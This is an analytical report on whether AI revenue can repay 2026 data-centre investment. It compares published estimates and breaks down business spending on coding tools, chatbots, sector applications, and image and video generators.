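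| Life of the assets | Yearly payment on $730 billion | Required revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $294 billion | $489 billion |
| 5 years | $193 billion | $321 billion |
| 6 years | $168 billion | $279 billion |
| 8 years | $137 billion | $228 billion |

Required revenue depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the return investors want. If they want 15% instead of 10%, required revenue rises by $42 billion, assuming the equipment lasts five years. If the equipment lasts three years instead of five, required revenue rises by $168 billion.

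Using a single life for everything is a simplification, since buildings outlast chips. Google spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres, which it expects to use for seven to forty. If servers last six years, buildings last twenty, and all four companies divide their spending as Google does, the required revenue is about $232 billion, almost the same as the table shows for an eight-year life. If servers last only three years, which Kshirsagar and Chen think is probably the most they will last, it is about $368 billion. The single five-year life therefore somewhat overstates the required revenue if the companies are right about their servers, and understates it if Kshirsagar and Chen are right.

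The 60% margin is also an assumption. At 50% the five-year requirement is $385 billion, and at 70% it is $275 billion. Some products have much lower margins today. Meta has told investors that Muse, its family of AI models, takes a lot of computing to run and will make a profit only after it becomes more efficient and its sales grow.

Finally, the calculation assumes that customers are there from the start. If they arrive two years late, investors are owed 21% more by then, so required revenue rises from $321 billion to $388 billion a year, even if the equipment still has its full five-year life left.

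These figures are what data centre owners must receive. End customers may have to pay much more, because model companies and application companies keep part of the money. In the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If all the data centres' income came through companies that spent the same share of revenue this way, customers would have to pay $669 billion a year for the owners to receive $321 billion. That is probably too high for the whole industry, since Google and Meta use many of their chips for their own products and don't share that revenue with a model company.

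Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If computing keeps taking 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, the company will need revenue averaging about $244 billion a year, or 3.6 times its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue in that quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so the target is plausible if growth slows gradually but very hard to reach if growth stops.

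Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If Anthropic still follows that rule, it thinks it could pay its bills even if growth were that low. However, it has signed or amended about $245 billion of commitments since June 2026, by AIStockWire's count, so the rule may be harder to follow now.

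### Each year's building adds to the total

The $321 billion would repay only what the four companies spend in 2026. In 2027 they will still need that revenue, and they will need more to repay whatever they build that year. Suppose they spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and the same in each year after that. Required revenue then builds up like this, again at a 10% return and a 60% margin:

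| Year | Capital expenditure | Total required revenue, 5-year life | Total required revenue, 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $730 billion | $321 billion | $228 billion |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $761 billion | $540 billion |
| 2028 | $1 trillion | $1.20 trillion | $853 billion |
| 2029 | $1 trillion | $1.64 trillion | $1.17 trillion |
| 2030 | $1 trillion | $2.08 trillion | $1.48 trillion |

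If equipment lasts five years, the 2026 equipment drops out of the total in 2031, and required revenue then stays at about $2.2 trillion as long as spending is constant. If it lasts eight years, required revenue keeps rising until 2034 and settles at about $2.5 trillion. Longer-lived equipment therefore lowers required revenue at first but raises it later, because more equipment is in use at once and investors' money is tied up for longer. The table leaves out everything built before 2026, which would increase required revenue, especially in the earlier years.

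Most of the $2.08 trillion comes from data centres that nobody has built yet. If the four companies stopped building at the end of 2026, they would need revenue of $321 billion a year for the assets built by then. They will see each year's sales before deciding on much of the next year's building, and they can cut back if sales disappoint. Asking whether AI can earn $2 trillion by 2030 is therefore a little misleading, because it implies that all the spending is already committed.

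Still, the companies are not entirely free to wait. Data centres take years to plan, and Alphabet has already signed $924 billion of purchase commitments. Amodei has said that a model company may lose customers to a competitor if it orders too little computing, and may not have the revenue to pay if it orders too much. A company that is more afraid of losing customers will keep building for some time after sales begin to slow.

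Amazon told investors in October that AWS could have revenue of $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. That would be nearly half of the $2.08 trillion, although much of AWS's business is unrelated to AI. Investors were still disappointed with Amazon's results.

### What others have estimated

David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, made the best-known early estimate in *AI's $200B Question* (2023). He started with Nvidia's AI chip sales, then about $50 billion a year, and doubled them to cover other data centre costs, such as energy and buildings. He doubled the total again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin, which brought the revenue needed to $200 billion. *AI's $600B Question* (2024) repeated the calculation with chip sales of $150 billion.

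Cahn's figures are the revenue needed over the whole life of one year's chips, with no profit for the cloud companies, though people often quote them as yearly requirements. A rough version of his method for 2026 would double the $730 billion, which already includes the buildings, to get $1.46 trillion. Over five years, that is $292 billion a year, close to the formula's $321 billion.

Bain's 2025 technology report estimated a much larger requirement of $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030. It expected the industry to invest about $500 billion a year by then, and assumed that cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue. By the formula above, five years of spending at $500 billion would require only about $1.1 trillion, assuming a five-year asset life. Bain's rule is stricter because it describes a mature cloud business in ordinary times, conditions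 that don't hold in any industry during a building boom. Under the same rule, the revenue needed in 2026 would be $2.9 trillion. Bain also sells advice on using AI, so it benefits when its readers take the subject seriously.

JPMorgan's estimate of November 2025 looks much easier to meet. The bank calculated that a 10% return on the AI investment it expected up to 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, which it illustrated as roughly $35 a month from every iPhone user. But that revenue would have to continue forever. If an asset lasts forever, its owner never has to recover the original capital, so the formula reduces to K × r. The yearly payment on $730 billion would then be $73 billion, compared with $193 billion at a five-year life. Chips do not last forever, and replacing them would take further revenue. JPMorgan also has a financial interest in the subject, as Dubach lists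 it among the firms helping to arrange the debt for the data centres.

The Economist's $2.5 trillion is the most recent of these estimates. It is higher than the formula's result for 2030 if building continues at $1 trillion a year, but the two would agree if model and application companies kept a small part of what customers pay. At that pace of building, $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion a year by 2030 seems a reasonable range for the revenue needed. Bain's figure falls within it, although Bain expected much less building.

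Dubach instead divides AI revenue by capital expenditure. The $63.2 billion of revenue he could trace to company filings and executives' statements covered only 9.2% of the $690 billion of spending planned for 2026. Telecom companies' revenue covered about 28% of their capital spending at the peak of the 1990s boom, which ended badly. The comparison is alarming, but the AI ratio sets a deliberately narrow count of 2025 revenue against 2026 spending, and it doesn't account for how long the assets will keep earning.

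### Does a dollar of model development bring in $1.70?

Menlo Ventures' ratio of $1.70 of revenue for each dollar spent on developing models, however, seems to show that the money is already coming back. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper report by 岳 (2026), gives the two figures behind the ratio: as of September 2026, businesses were spending $176.8 billion a year on using AI, and developers $102.5 billion on building models.

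Besides the cost of serving customers, the $102.5 billion leaves out what AI companies spend on sales and administration, and what they spent on models in earlier years. It includes data centres only to the extent that developers pay to use them. The $176.8 billion excludes consumers' subscriptions, which help to pay for the same models. The two sums are therefore not comparable, and the problem with their ratio is not simply that it is too high.

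In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. That is $1.68 of revenue for every dollar of that spending, almost exactly Menlo's figure, yet Anthropic still made a small operating loss. At $1.70, then, a company like Anthropic roughly breaks even, but it has not begun to recover its losses from earlier years.

Data centre owners are worse off. They need $321 billion each year to repay the 2026 spending. Menlo's $176.8 billion is about 55% of that, and they would not receive all of it.

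The ratio could still show a trend. If Menlo measured it the same way every year and it kept rising, sales would be growing faster than the cost of developing models, which has to happen before investors can be repaid. Parekh's figures, which also include the cost of serving customers, already show this for Anthropic. The company's spending on computing fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. This is the best evidence so far that a model company's revenue can catch up with its costs, but Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter makes it less certain that the improvement will last.

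Menlo's own data are also a reason for caution. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the average company in its survey spent about 2.5 times what it had planned on AI, while the median company spent only 1.2 times its plan. A few very heavy users account for much of the growth, so revenue could fall quickly if they decide they have overspent, even if most customers carry on as before.

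## What businesses pay for coding tools and for other work

The Menlo Ventures report of November 2026 has the fullest published breakdown of what businesses buy. It puts spending on AI applications at $77.3 billion a year. Businesses spend $34.0 billion of that on coding tools and $25.0 billion on chatbots, leaving $18.3 billion for every other kind of finished AI product, from legal research to hiring software. They spend roughly another $100 billion a year on AI outside applications, mostly on direct access to models. This spending matters more than anything in the breakdown to whether AI earns enough outside software engineering, but no published figure shows how much of it is for coding.

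### How Menlo counts

岳 reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for Menlo between September 8 and 26. Together they oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of the $176.8 billion that Menlo estimates for the whole market, so the total depends heavily on Menlo's own model. For that model, Menlo sorts AI companies by sector, age and how they sell, and estimates their revenue from public information and press coverage, according to *2025*, the previous edition of the report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025).

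The total probably covers worldwide spending, although the respondents are American. 岳 describes it as global, and the 2025 edition compares its total with the worldwide software market, but Dubach treats the 2025 total as American spending.

Menlo's revenue figures, including the $176.8 billion, are annualised run rates as of September, according to THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026). SaaStr misreads the total as what enterprises will spend in 2026. Spending was much lower in January, so the year's actual total will probably be below $176.8 billion.

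Menlo now gives $33 billion for 2025, down from the $37 billion it originally published, probably because it now counts $4.0 billion for training models separately as development. Growth from the original $37 billion to Menlo's latest total would be 4.8 times, instead of the 5.4 times Menlo reports. Even 5.4 may be too high, because the 2025 edition presents its total as money companies spent during the year, so Menlo may be comparing the pace in one month with a whole year's average.

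Growth is also very uneven. The share of enterprises that pay for AI rose only from 55% to 65%, according to THE Journal, so most of the increase came from companies that were already paying. Average spending among respondents reached 4.7 times the previous year's level, but the median reached only 2.2 times. If ten companies each spent $1 million last year and nine of them now spend $2.2 million, the tenth would have to spend $27.2 million to bring the average to $4.7 million. With fewer than 400 respondents, a few companies like that can change the average a great deal.

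Menlo has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, the service whose traffic it uses to show that agents now account for 80% of tokens. It has also invested in companies that sell AI for law and finance, so it has less reason to exaggerate coding's share of the market than the market's size. Its breakdown of the market by kind of work is therefore probably more trustworthy than its total.

### Where the application money goes

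SaaStr lists Menlo's figures for five departments. With the figures for coding, chatbots and healthcare, they account for all but $6.8 billion of application spending:

| Kind of application | Yearly pace, September 2026 | Growth since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7 times |
| Chatbots and general assistants | $25.0 billion | 3.0 times |
| Healthcare | $3.7 billion | about 2.5 times |
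| Customer success | $2.7 billion | 4.3 times |
| IT | $1.6 billion | 2.3 times |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | 3.6 times |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | 1.8 times |
| HR | $0.9 billion | 2.5 times |
| Everything else | $6.8 billion | about 2.7 times |

The growth rates for healthcare and "everything else" come from dividing the 2026 figures by those in the 2025 edition. "Customer success" covers answering customers' questions and keeping them happy after a sale. "Everything else" includes law, finance, government, design and tools for creators.

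Spending on applications other than coding tools and chatbots rose from $6.8 billion to $18.3 billion, a factor of 2.7. That is fast growth for software, but their share of application spending fell from 35% to 24% because spending on coding tools grew much faster. Coding tools accounted for about half of the year's increase in application spending.

Marketing grew slowest of the five departments and is the closest to creative work. Tully and colleagues attributed its 2025 spending largely to generating content and improving campaigns. Growth may have been slow because marketing staff write their copy in ChatGPT or Claude, and that spending is counted under chatbots. If so, AI is doing marketing work that isn't included in the $1.2 billion, but the marketing department isn't paying much extra for it.

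For 2025, Menlo counted $360 million in business spending on creator tools and about $510 million on design, together less than 5% of application spending. Both now fall within "everything else". If they kept their share of that group, they would come to about $2.4 billion. They can't have grown as fast as coding, since that would bring them to $6.7 billion and leave almost nothing for law, finance and government. Many buyers of creative tools are individuals, whose purchases aren't included in business spending.

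Some of the non-coding revenue is money that customers were already spending on software. Established software companies take 91% of AI spending in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in HR, while newer AI companies take 96% of it in coding. Menlo asked where the past year's additional AI spending came from, and 13% of it had moved from established companies' ordinary software licences to the same companies' AI products. That is about $18 billion by SaaStr's figures. When ServiceNow, the leading company in IT, converts a licence into an AI subscription at the same price, its AI revenue rises but the customer pays nothing extra. The sale helps to repay a data centre only if ServiceNow then spends more on computing.

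All these sums are small compared with the revenue needed to repay the investment. The $18.3 billion is 6% of the roughly $321 billion a year that would repay the four largest data centre owners' spending in 2026. Adding chatbots raises that to 13%, before subtracting what application and model companies keep.

### The $100 billion outside applications

Subtracting applications from Menlo's total leaves $99.5 billion. The best guide to what that includes is the 2025 edition, which counted two kinds of spending outside applications, apart from training. Companies spent $12.5 billion on model APIs, which let their own software send requests to a model and are billed by the token. They spent another $1.5 billion on software that stores and retrieves the data models work on, from companies such as Databricks and Snowflake. If Menlo has kept those categories, this spending has grown about sevenfold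 in a year, nearly as fast as spending on coding tools.

Most of this spending goes to three companies. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined $122.7 billion a year, including $24.0 billion for their coding agents. Menlo puts the market for AI assistants at $9.5 billion excluding the three companies' own products, which implies that their chatbots bring in about $15.5 billion. Nearly all of the remaining revenue, about $83 billion, must come from API sales.

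An API bill shows how many tokens a customer used, but not what for. The customer may be Cursor, which uses Claude to write code, or a bank that has built its own system for answering customers' questions. A software company may use one account for both kinds of work. Companies' financial statements don't separate the two either, though Anthropic and OpenAI could probably make a good estimate from the requests they receive.

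If none of the $99.5 billion is for coding, coding makes up 19% of business spending on AI. If all of it is, the share is 76%. Two estimates help to narrow the range:

- Prior's report of coding's share of business tokens, between a third and a half, would put $33 billion to $50 billion of the $99.5 billion under coding, if tokens for coding cost about the same as others.
- SemiAnalysis, whose estimate The Economist cited, thinks that coding brings in over half of the combined recurring revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter pace was $68 billion a year and OpenAI expects about $36 billion in 2026, so half would be $52 billion. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex supply $24 billion of that, which leaves at least $28 billion to come from elsewhere, mostly APIs.

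Together these figures suggest that coding makes up between 35% and 47% of what businesses spend on AI. The rest, roughly $93 billion to $115 billion a year, would be for other work. That is far more than the $18.3 billion for specialised applications, and it supports the optimists' view that AI is already a large business outside coding. But that range depends on two rough estimates by other people, and nobody has traced most of this spending to a particular kind of work.

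Menlo may also count some money twice. Programmers' payments to Cursor count as application spending, and the part that Cursor passes on to Anthropic counts again as API spending. The method in the 2025 edition has no step to remove this overlap. By Menlo's figures, application companies other than the three laboratories earn about $38 billion a year. If they all passed on 60% of their revenue, as Cursor does, Menlo's total would be about $23 billion too high. The true overlap is probably smaller, because a tool that answers a few legal questions uses fewer tokens than one that rewrites a program.

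### What the sellers' own figures show

Anthropic's accounts fit Menlo's estimates well. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of API spending, or about $48 billion a year. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, describes Anthropic as far ahead of OpenAI in coding, so Claude Code should bring in more than half of the $24 billion that it and Codex earn together. API and Claude Code revenue would then total at least $60 billion a year, before counting Claude's business subscriptions, compared with Anthropic's actual revenue pace of $68 billion.

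OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. Its 31% of API spending comes to about $27 billion, but it expects total revenue of about $36 billion in 2026. That would leave $9 billion for Codex, ChatGPT's business customers and consumer subscriptions, which is far too little. Part of the gap may come from timing, because OpenAI's pace in September was presumably above its average for the year. Microsoft's resales may explain more of it, because a survey of buyers would count their full price and OpenAI's revenue does not. Even so, Menlo's estimates of OpenAI's API sales and of the total are probably too high.

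*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by the rival investor a16z, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of what large companies spend on models. Menlo's 2025 edition put Anthropic first, with 40% of API spending to OpenAI's 27%. a16z has invested in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic, so each investor ranked a company it had backed first. The rankings could both have been right, because a16z's respondents were looking ahead to 2026 and their spending may have included ChatGPT subscriptions as well as APIs. Anthropic's revenue has since overtaken OpenAI's, which supports Menlo's ranking for now.

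Anthropic depends more on programmers than OpenAI does. Menlo estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%. If OpenAI receives a larger share of API spending, then more of that spending is likely to be for work other than coding.

Rojas credits Anthropic's lead partly to how hard it is for an engineering team to switch once it has built its testing and review around one model, but adds that a single strong release from a rival could soon change the market shares. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, to about 45% in three months, which supports that caution. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Whether programmers switch to Codex matters a great deal to Anthropic's shareholders but much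 less to the owners of data centres, since either company will rent computing from them.

Some of Anthropic's competitors in coding tools are also its customers. Independent coding companies, led by Cursor, Cognition and Factory, and app builders such as Lovable now earn $10.1 billion a year by Menlo's count, 2.9 times as much as in 2025. They grew even as revenue from the model companies' own coding products rose from about $1 billion to $24 billion. If they all pay 60% of their revenue to model companies, as Cursor does, those companies receive about $6 billion of the $10.1 billion. A model company therefore loses some API revenue when its own coding agent wins customers from Cursor.

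Payment records provide a check that doesn't depend on Menlo's model. Ramp, which provides company cards and software for paying bills, can see what more than 85,000 American businesses pay for AI. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data peaked in July. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) shows their spending rising again in October, when total AI spending reached a new high, 1.65% above September's.

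A rise of 1.65% a month compounds to about 22% a year, whereas Menlo's figure of 5.4 times a year requires about 15% a month. One month is too short to establish a trend, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of the large enterprises that Menlo surveyed. Still, Menlo finished its survey in September, so a slowdown in the autumn would not appear in its figures. Kharazian had already written a series of posts on signs that the assumption of rapid growth was starting to fail. If the October pace continued, the market would grow far too slowly to produce the revenue that the data centres will need by 2030.

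### Law, medicine and customer service

Companies that sell AI to lawyers, doctors and customer service departments are successful by the normal standards of software. SaaStr's *Top 10 Learnings from Sapphire Ventures 2026 Software x AI Report* lists more than 80 AI companies with at least $100 million a year in recurring revenue. They include Harvey, which sells to law firms, Abridge, which writes up doctors' consultations, and Sierra, whose agents answer customers' questions. Sapphire is another venture capital firm, and it defines AI companies broadly enough to include Anduril, a weapons manufacturer.

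Claude Code and Codex together bring in 240 times the $100 million threshold that these companies have passed. Some of the companies may be well above it, but even if Harvey, Abridge and Sierra each earned $500 million, their combined revenue for a year would be about what Anthropic takes in every eight days.

Medicine is the largest of these markets. Much of the spending goes on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes for the patient's record. Tully and colleagues report that clinicians spend about an hour on documentation for every five hours of care, and that scribes can cut that time by more than half. Health systems paid $600 million for scribes in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the year before. Microsoft's Nuance led the market, ahead of Abridge and Ambience. Total spending on AI in healthcare has since risen from $1.5 billion to $3.7 billion. Hospitals are slow buyers,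 so this growth is good evidence that AI can sell well outside coding when it takes over a task that staff dislike and the employer already pays for.

Customer service, led by Sierra and Decagon, is growing faster than coding. It grew 4.3-fold in a year but, at $2.7 billion, is still only a twelfth of the size.

Menlo counted $650 million of spending on legal AI tools in 2025. If these tools have since grown at the same rate as the rest of "everything else", they now bring in about $1.8 billion. Harvey and its competitor Legora, in which Menlo has invested, have both rebuilt their contract review around agents. They also compete with the companies that supply their models, because law firms can use Claude or ChatGPT directly. That spending is counted under chatbots or APIs, so the figures for legal tools understate how much legal work AI is doing.

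By these figures, spending on AI for medicine, customer service and law totals about $8 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what businesses pay for coding tools. All three markets have probably at least doubled in a year, so the sceptics are wrong if they mean that other professions aren't buying. Their stronger point is that these markets started so small that even very fast growth adds little to the total.

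It is less clear how much of this money adds to companies' existing software spending. Menlo attributes 55% of the additional AI spending to new budgets. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* cites figures from Zip, a maker of purchasing software, as evidence that companies are moving money from traditional software to AI. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra accounted for 8% of the spending in Zip's data. The two findings are compatible, because Menlo also attributes 22% of the additional AI spending to software budgets.

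### Does coding bring in 70% of AI revenue?

People who doubt that AI sells outside programming sometimes cite a much higher share for coding. McKay's *Coding Agents Now Drive 70% of AI Revenue. What That Means*, online by August 2026, states that 70% of "major AI revenue" comes from coding. McKay describes the figure as a data point that "landed last week", but doesn't say who calculated it or which revenue counts as major. McKay's company, Enterprise DNA, sells AI agents and consulting to marketing agencies, and McKay uses the figure to persuade them to buy. The figure can't be traced any further, so it can only be checked against other evidence.

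Menlo reports that Claude Code and Codex together hold 70% of the market for coding tools. This figure is easy to confuse with McKay's 70%, but it is a share of coding revenue, not of AI revenue. Menlo published it in November, too late for it to be McKay's source.

Coding makes up 44% of application spending, less than the claimed 70%. Leaving out chatbots raises the share to 65%, close to the claim, but a definition of AI revenue that excludes ChatGPT is strange.

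For coding to make up about 70% of all business spending on AI, it would have to account for about $124 billion of the $176.8 billion. Coding applications supply $34 billion of that, so the other $90 billion would have to come from the $99.5 billion that businesses spend outside applications. That would leave about $10 billion for everything else, so businesses would have to be spending very little on using APIs to answer customers, search documents or process insurance claims.

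"Major AI revenue" could also mean the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $104 billion a year. Seventy percent of that is $73 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's revenue came from coding, OpenAI would have to earn another $5 billion from it. That is possible, but some of Anthropic's customers are certainly not programmers. SemiAnalysis's "over half" is a more believable figure for the two companies.

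The claim might be true of Anthropic alone, but it is almost certainly wrong about AI revenue in general. Counting consumer chatbot subscriptions would lower coding's share further.

### Why estimates for 2025 differ fortyfold

Arguments about AI revenue often go wrong before they reach the question of coding, because the two sides start from different totals. Dubach lines up the main estimates for 2025:

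| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $1.478 trillion | Nearly everything sold with AI in it, including phones, computers, chips and consulting |
| IDC | $307 billion | AI software, services and related hardware for organisations, including older kinds of AI |
| Sum of sellers' run rates | $100–135 billion | AI revenue of model, cloud and software companies, with overlaps removed |
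| Filings and executives' dollar figures only | $63–73 billion | The part of that sum with the best evidence behind it |
| Menlo | $37 billion | Businesses' spending on generative AI, including $4 billion for training |

Hardware accounts for most of the difference between Gartner's and IDC's figures. Phones, personal computers, servers and chips make up $865 billion, or nearly three-fifths, of Gartner's total. Generative AI models, the product that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, make up $14.2 billion, or 1%.

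IDC leaves out consumers' devices but includes AI that isn't generative, such as programs that predict demand or detect fraud. It estimated that generative AI made up about 17% of AI spending in 2024 and would reach 32% by 2028. Applying the 17% to IDC's 2025 total gives about $52 billion, which is not very far from Menlo's $37 billion. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two therefore comes from IDC's inclusion of older kinds of AI.

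The third estimate adds up the revenue that sellers such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have disclosed. It is higher than Menlo's partly because it includes subscriptions that people buy for themselves. It also counts cloud companies' revenue from running models for customers, which Menlo left out, and it uses run rates from the end of 2025 and early 2026, when sales were well above the 2025 average.

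The $63 billion to $73 billion range is the safest figure, but it leaves out all of Anthropic's sales. Dubach excluded them because, when he compiled the range in May, the best evidence for the company's revenue was its chief executive's remarks.

Gartner forecasts $2.5 trillion of AI spending in 2026, the same as The Economist's estimate of the yearly revenue that AI will need by the end of the decade. But much of Gartner's total is spending on chips and servers, which is part of the investment that customers have to repay, so the forecast doesn't show that AI already earns enough.

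Dubach says he will drop his main finding about the gap between investment and revenue if revenue that meets his strict standard reaches $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. If it is still below $150 billion at the end of 2027, he will regard his concern as confirmed. Anthropic's accounts are now public, and adding its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year to his lower figure gives about $131 billion. That total does not remove any overlap with the cloud companies or include their growth since May.

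## What image, video and design tools earn

Image, video and design tools bring in between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year, compared with the $34 billion that businesses alone pay for coding tools. The estimate is rough because most of the sellers are private companies, which tend to disclose their revenue only when it is good.

### The main sellers

The largest is probably Higgsfield, which sells AI video to consumer brands and to studios that make short dramas for phones. ClawBeat's *Higgsfield Hit $1B in Annualized Revenue in 18 Months* (2026) summarises a newsletter post about the company, so its $1 billion figure is second-hand. Higgsfield spreads each annual subscription over twelve months and leaves out enterprise deals that have not started yet, which is a fairly strict way to count revenue.

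Adobe, which makes Photoshop, reported that recurring revenue from the products it calls "AI-first" passed $650 million in the quarter to August 28, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands*. These products include Firefly, Adobe's image and video generator, but also an assistant for reading PDF documents.

Kling, the video generator of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, earned revenue of more than 850 million yuan from April to June, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). At about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, that is a pace of $500 million a year.

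Midjourney, which makes images, has never taken outside investment and so has little reason to publish accounts. *0融资、年赚34亿！AI生图王者首次出手，买下一家24人的AI占星公司* (晨阳, 2026) says in its headline that the company earns 3.4 billion yuan a year, also about $500 million. The Chinese verb 赚 can refer to profit or revenue. The table lists the figure as revenue, the more cautious reading.

Two smaller sellers have announced revenue milestones. Magnific has passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding*), and HeyGen, which makes videos around a real person's face and voice, has passed $200 million (HeyGen, 2026).

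| Seller | Yearly pace | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgsfield | $1 billion | October 2026 | Company-stated, second-hand |
| Adobe, all "AI-first" products | $650 million | August 2026 | Company-stated |
| Midjourney | $500 million | July 2026 | Press estimate |
| Kling | $500 million | April–June 2026 | Company-stated quarter, multiplied by four |
| Magnific | $300 million | November 2026 | Company-stated |
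| HeyGen | $200 million | June 2026 | Company-stated |
| Total | $3.15 billion | | |

None of these figures is audited, and the total leaves out Runway, Synthesia, Photoroom, Canva's AI products and ByteDance's video model Seedance. DoNews' *BAT同台投资30亿美元，可灵完成视频生成最高融资* (2026) lists funding rounds of $315 million for Runway and $200 million for Synthesia, which show that investors expect a lot from these companies but not how much they sell. As a rough guess, the omitted sellers might add $1 billion or $2 billion to the total.

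Some of the $3.15 billion may be counted twice. Nearly half of Kling's revenue comes from a few very large customers, some of which are themselves video apps. If the table already included all of these customers, the total would fall by about $240 million. If, on top of that, half of Adobe's figure came from documents and other non-creative work, the total would be about $2.6 billion.

Even $5 billion is only 1.6% of the roughly $321 billion a year needed to repay the 2026 data centres.

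### Kling's plateau

Kling is the only one of these video businesses with detailed public finances, because its parent, Kuaishou, is listed in Hong Kong. Kuaishou put Kling's run rate at $240 million in December 2025, and 界面新闻's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026) reports that it had nearly reached $500 million by March. In July investors agreed to put up to $3 billion into Kling at a valuation of about $18 billion.

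Growth then seems to have stopped for a while. Second-quarter revenue works out at about the same $500 million a year, and brokers expected the third quarter to be flat too, as DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* reports. The plateau doesn't show in the year-on-year comparison, because second-quarter revenue was more than 200% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

Competition is one likely reason. DoNews puts Seedance's reach in the Chinese short-drama industry at nearly 95%. An August 2026 investigation by 每日经济新闻, *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！*, used internal Kling data to show how exposed the business is to losing a few large customers. Kling sells subscriptions to individual creators and API access to companies. In the first quarter, the API brought in about 60% of revenue, and more than 80% of API revenue came from a handful of very large customers. Eight of the ten largest were outside China, and three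 of those eight spent less with Kling in April because of competition.

Kling replied that the dependence is mutual, since its big customers are platforms that serve many small creators. That is partly right, but the creators are the platforms' customers, and a platform that offers several models can send their requests to whichever is cheapest.

Kuaishou released its next model, Kling 4.0, to all users in October. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that, according to management, sales rose afterwards, and both the number of paying users and the amount each one pays grew. So the plateau may already be over. If so, video revenue depends on having the best current model, and the seller has to pay for a new one every few months.

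Higgsfield's growth looks more likely to last, at least by its own account. Business customers who joined at least a year ago now spend more than three times what they spent at first, even counting those who left. But that group includes only customers who joined in the first six of Higgsfield's 18 months. The earliest customers of a fast-growing product are often its most enthusiastic, so later ones may not increase their spending as much.

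### How much of a bundle is new money?

Suppose a designer pays $60 a month for a set of design programs, and the seller adds an image generator. If the price stays at $60, the generator brings in no new revenue, although the seller may start to describe the whole $60 as AI revenue. If the price rises to $65, the new revenue is $5. If the designer would have left for a rival without the generator, the whole $60 depends on AI, but this doesn't show up in any accounts because the seller's revenue is no higher than last month's.

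Adobe's "AI-first" figure largely avoids the problem because it covers only specific products, not ordinary Photoshop subscriptions that now include AI. The company's total recurring revenue is $27.5 billion, up 11.2% from a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Adobe (NASDAQ:ADBE) Beats Q3 CY2026 Sales Expectations* (2026). AI-first products make up about 2.4% of that total.

Adobe's AI-first products account for a larger share of its growth than of its revenue. Total recurring revenue rose by about $2.8 billion in the year. AI-first revenue rose by more than 150%, from roughly $260 million to $650 million, which was about $390 million, or 14%, of the total increase. Without those products, Adobe would have grown by about 9.7% instead of 11.2%. The difference would be smaller if some buyers gave up another Adobe subscription to pay for the new one.

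After more than three years of selling generative AI to professional designers, Adobe gets perhaps 1.5 percentage points of extra growth from products built around it. AI inside Photoshop may also be keeping customers from leaving, which could be worth much more to Adobe's shareholders. But for the owners of data centres, it adds a new user of their chips without adding a new source of revenue.

Canva, an online design program with many non-professional users, is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *AI Companions, Video Generators and Coding Tools Spawn a New App Boom* attributes Canva's growth mainly to its AI tools. But a subscription also includes templates, fonts and stock photographs, and there is no correct way to divide the price between these and the AI tools. The same problem arises on a larger scale with CapCut, a video editor with 736 million monthly users on phones, because AI runs its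 most popular features.

PYMNTS also reports that the share of customers paying for AI at Notion, a note-taking program, rose from 20% to more than 50% in a year, and that AI features now account for about half of its recurring revenue. Some of that rise may come from moving AI into plans that customers already buy. The increase in total revenue per customer is a more useful measure, but sellers seldom publish it next to their AI figures.

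### What an image and a minute of video cost

An image generator uses a chip for a few seconds per image. If an image takes 15 seconds on an H100 chip that rents for $2.40 an hour, the computing costs one cent. Video takes far more calculation because the generator has to produce many frames that fit together, 120 for a five-second clip at 24 frames a second. If a clip takes the same chip five minutes, it costs 20 cents, and the twelve clips in a minute of video cost $2.40, as much as 240 images.

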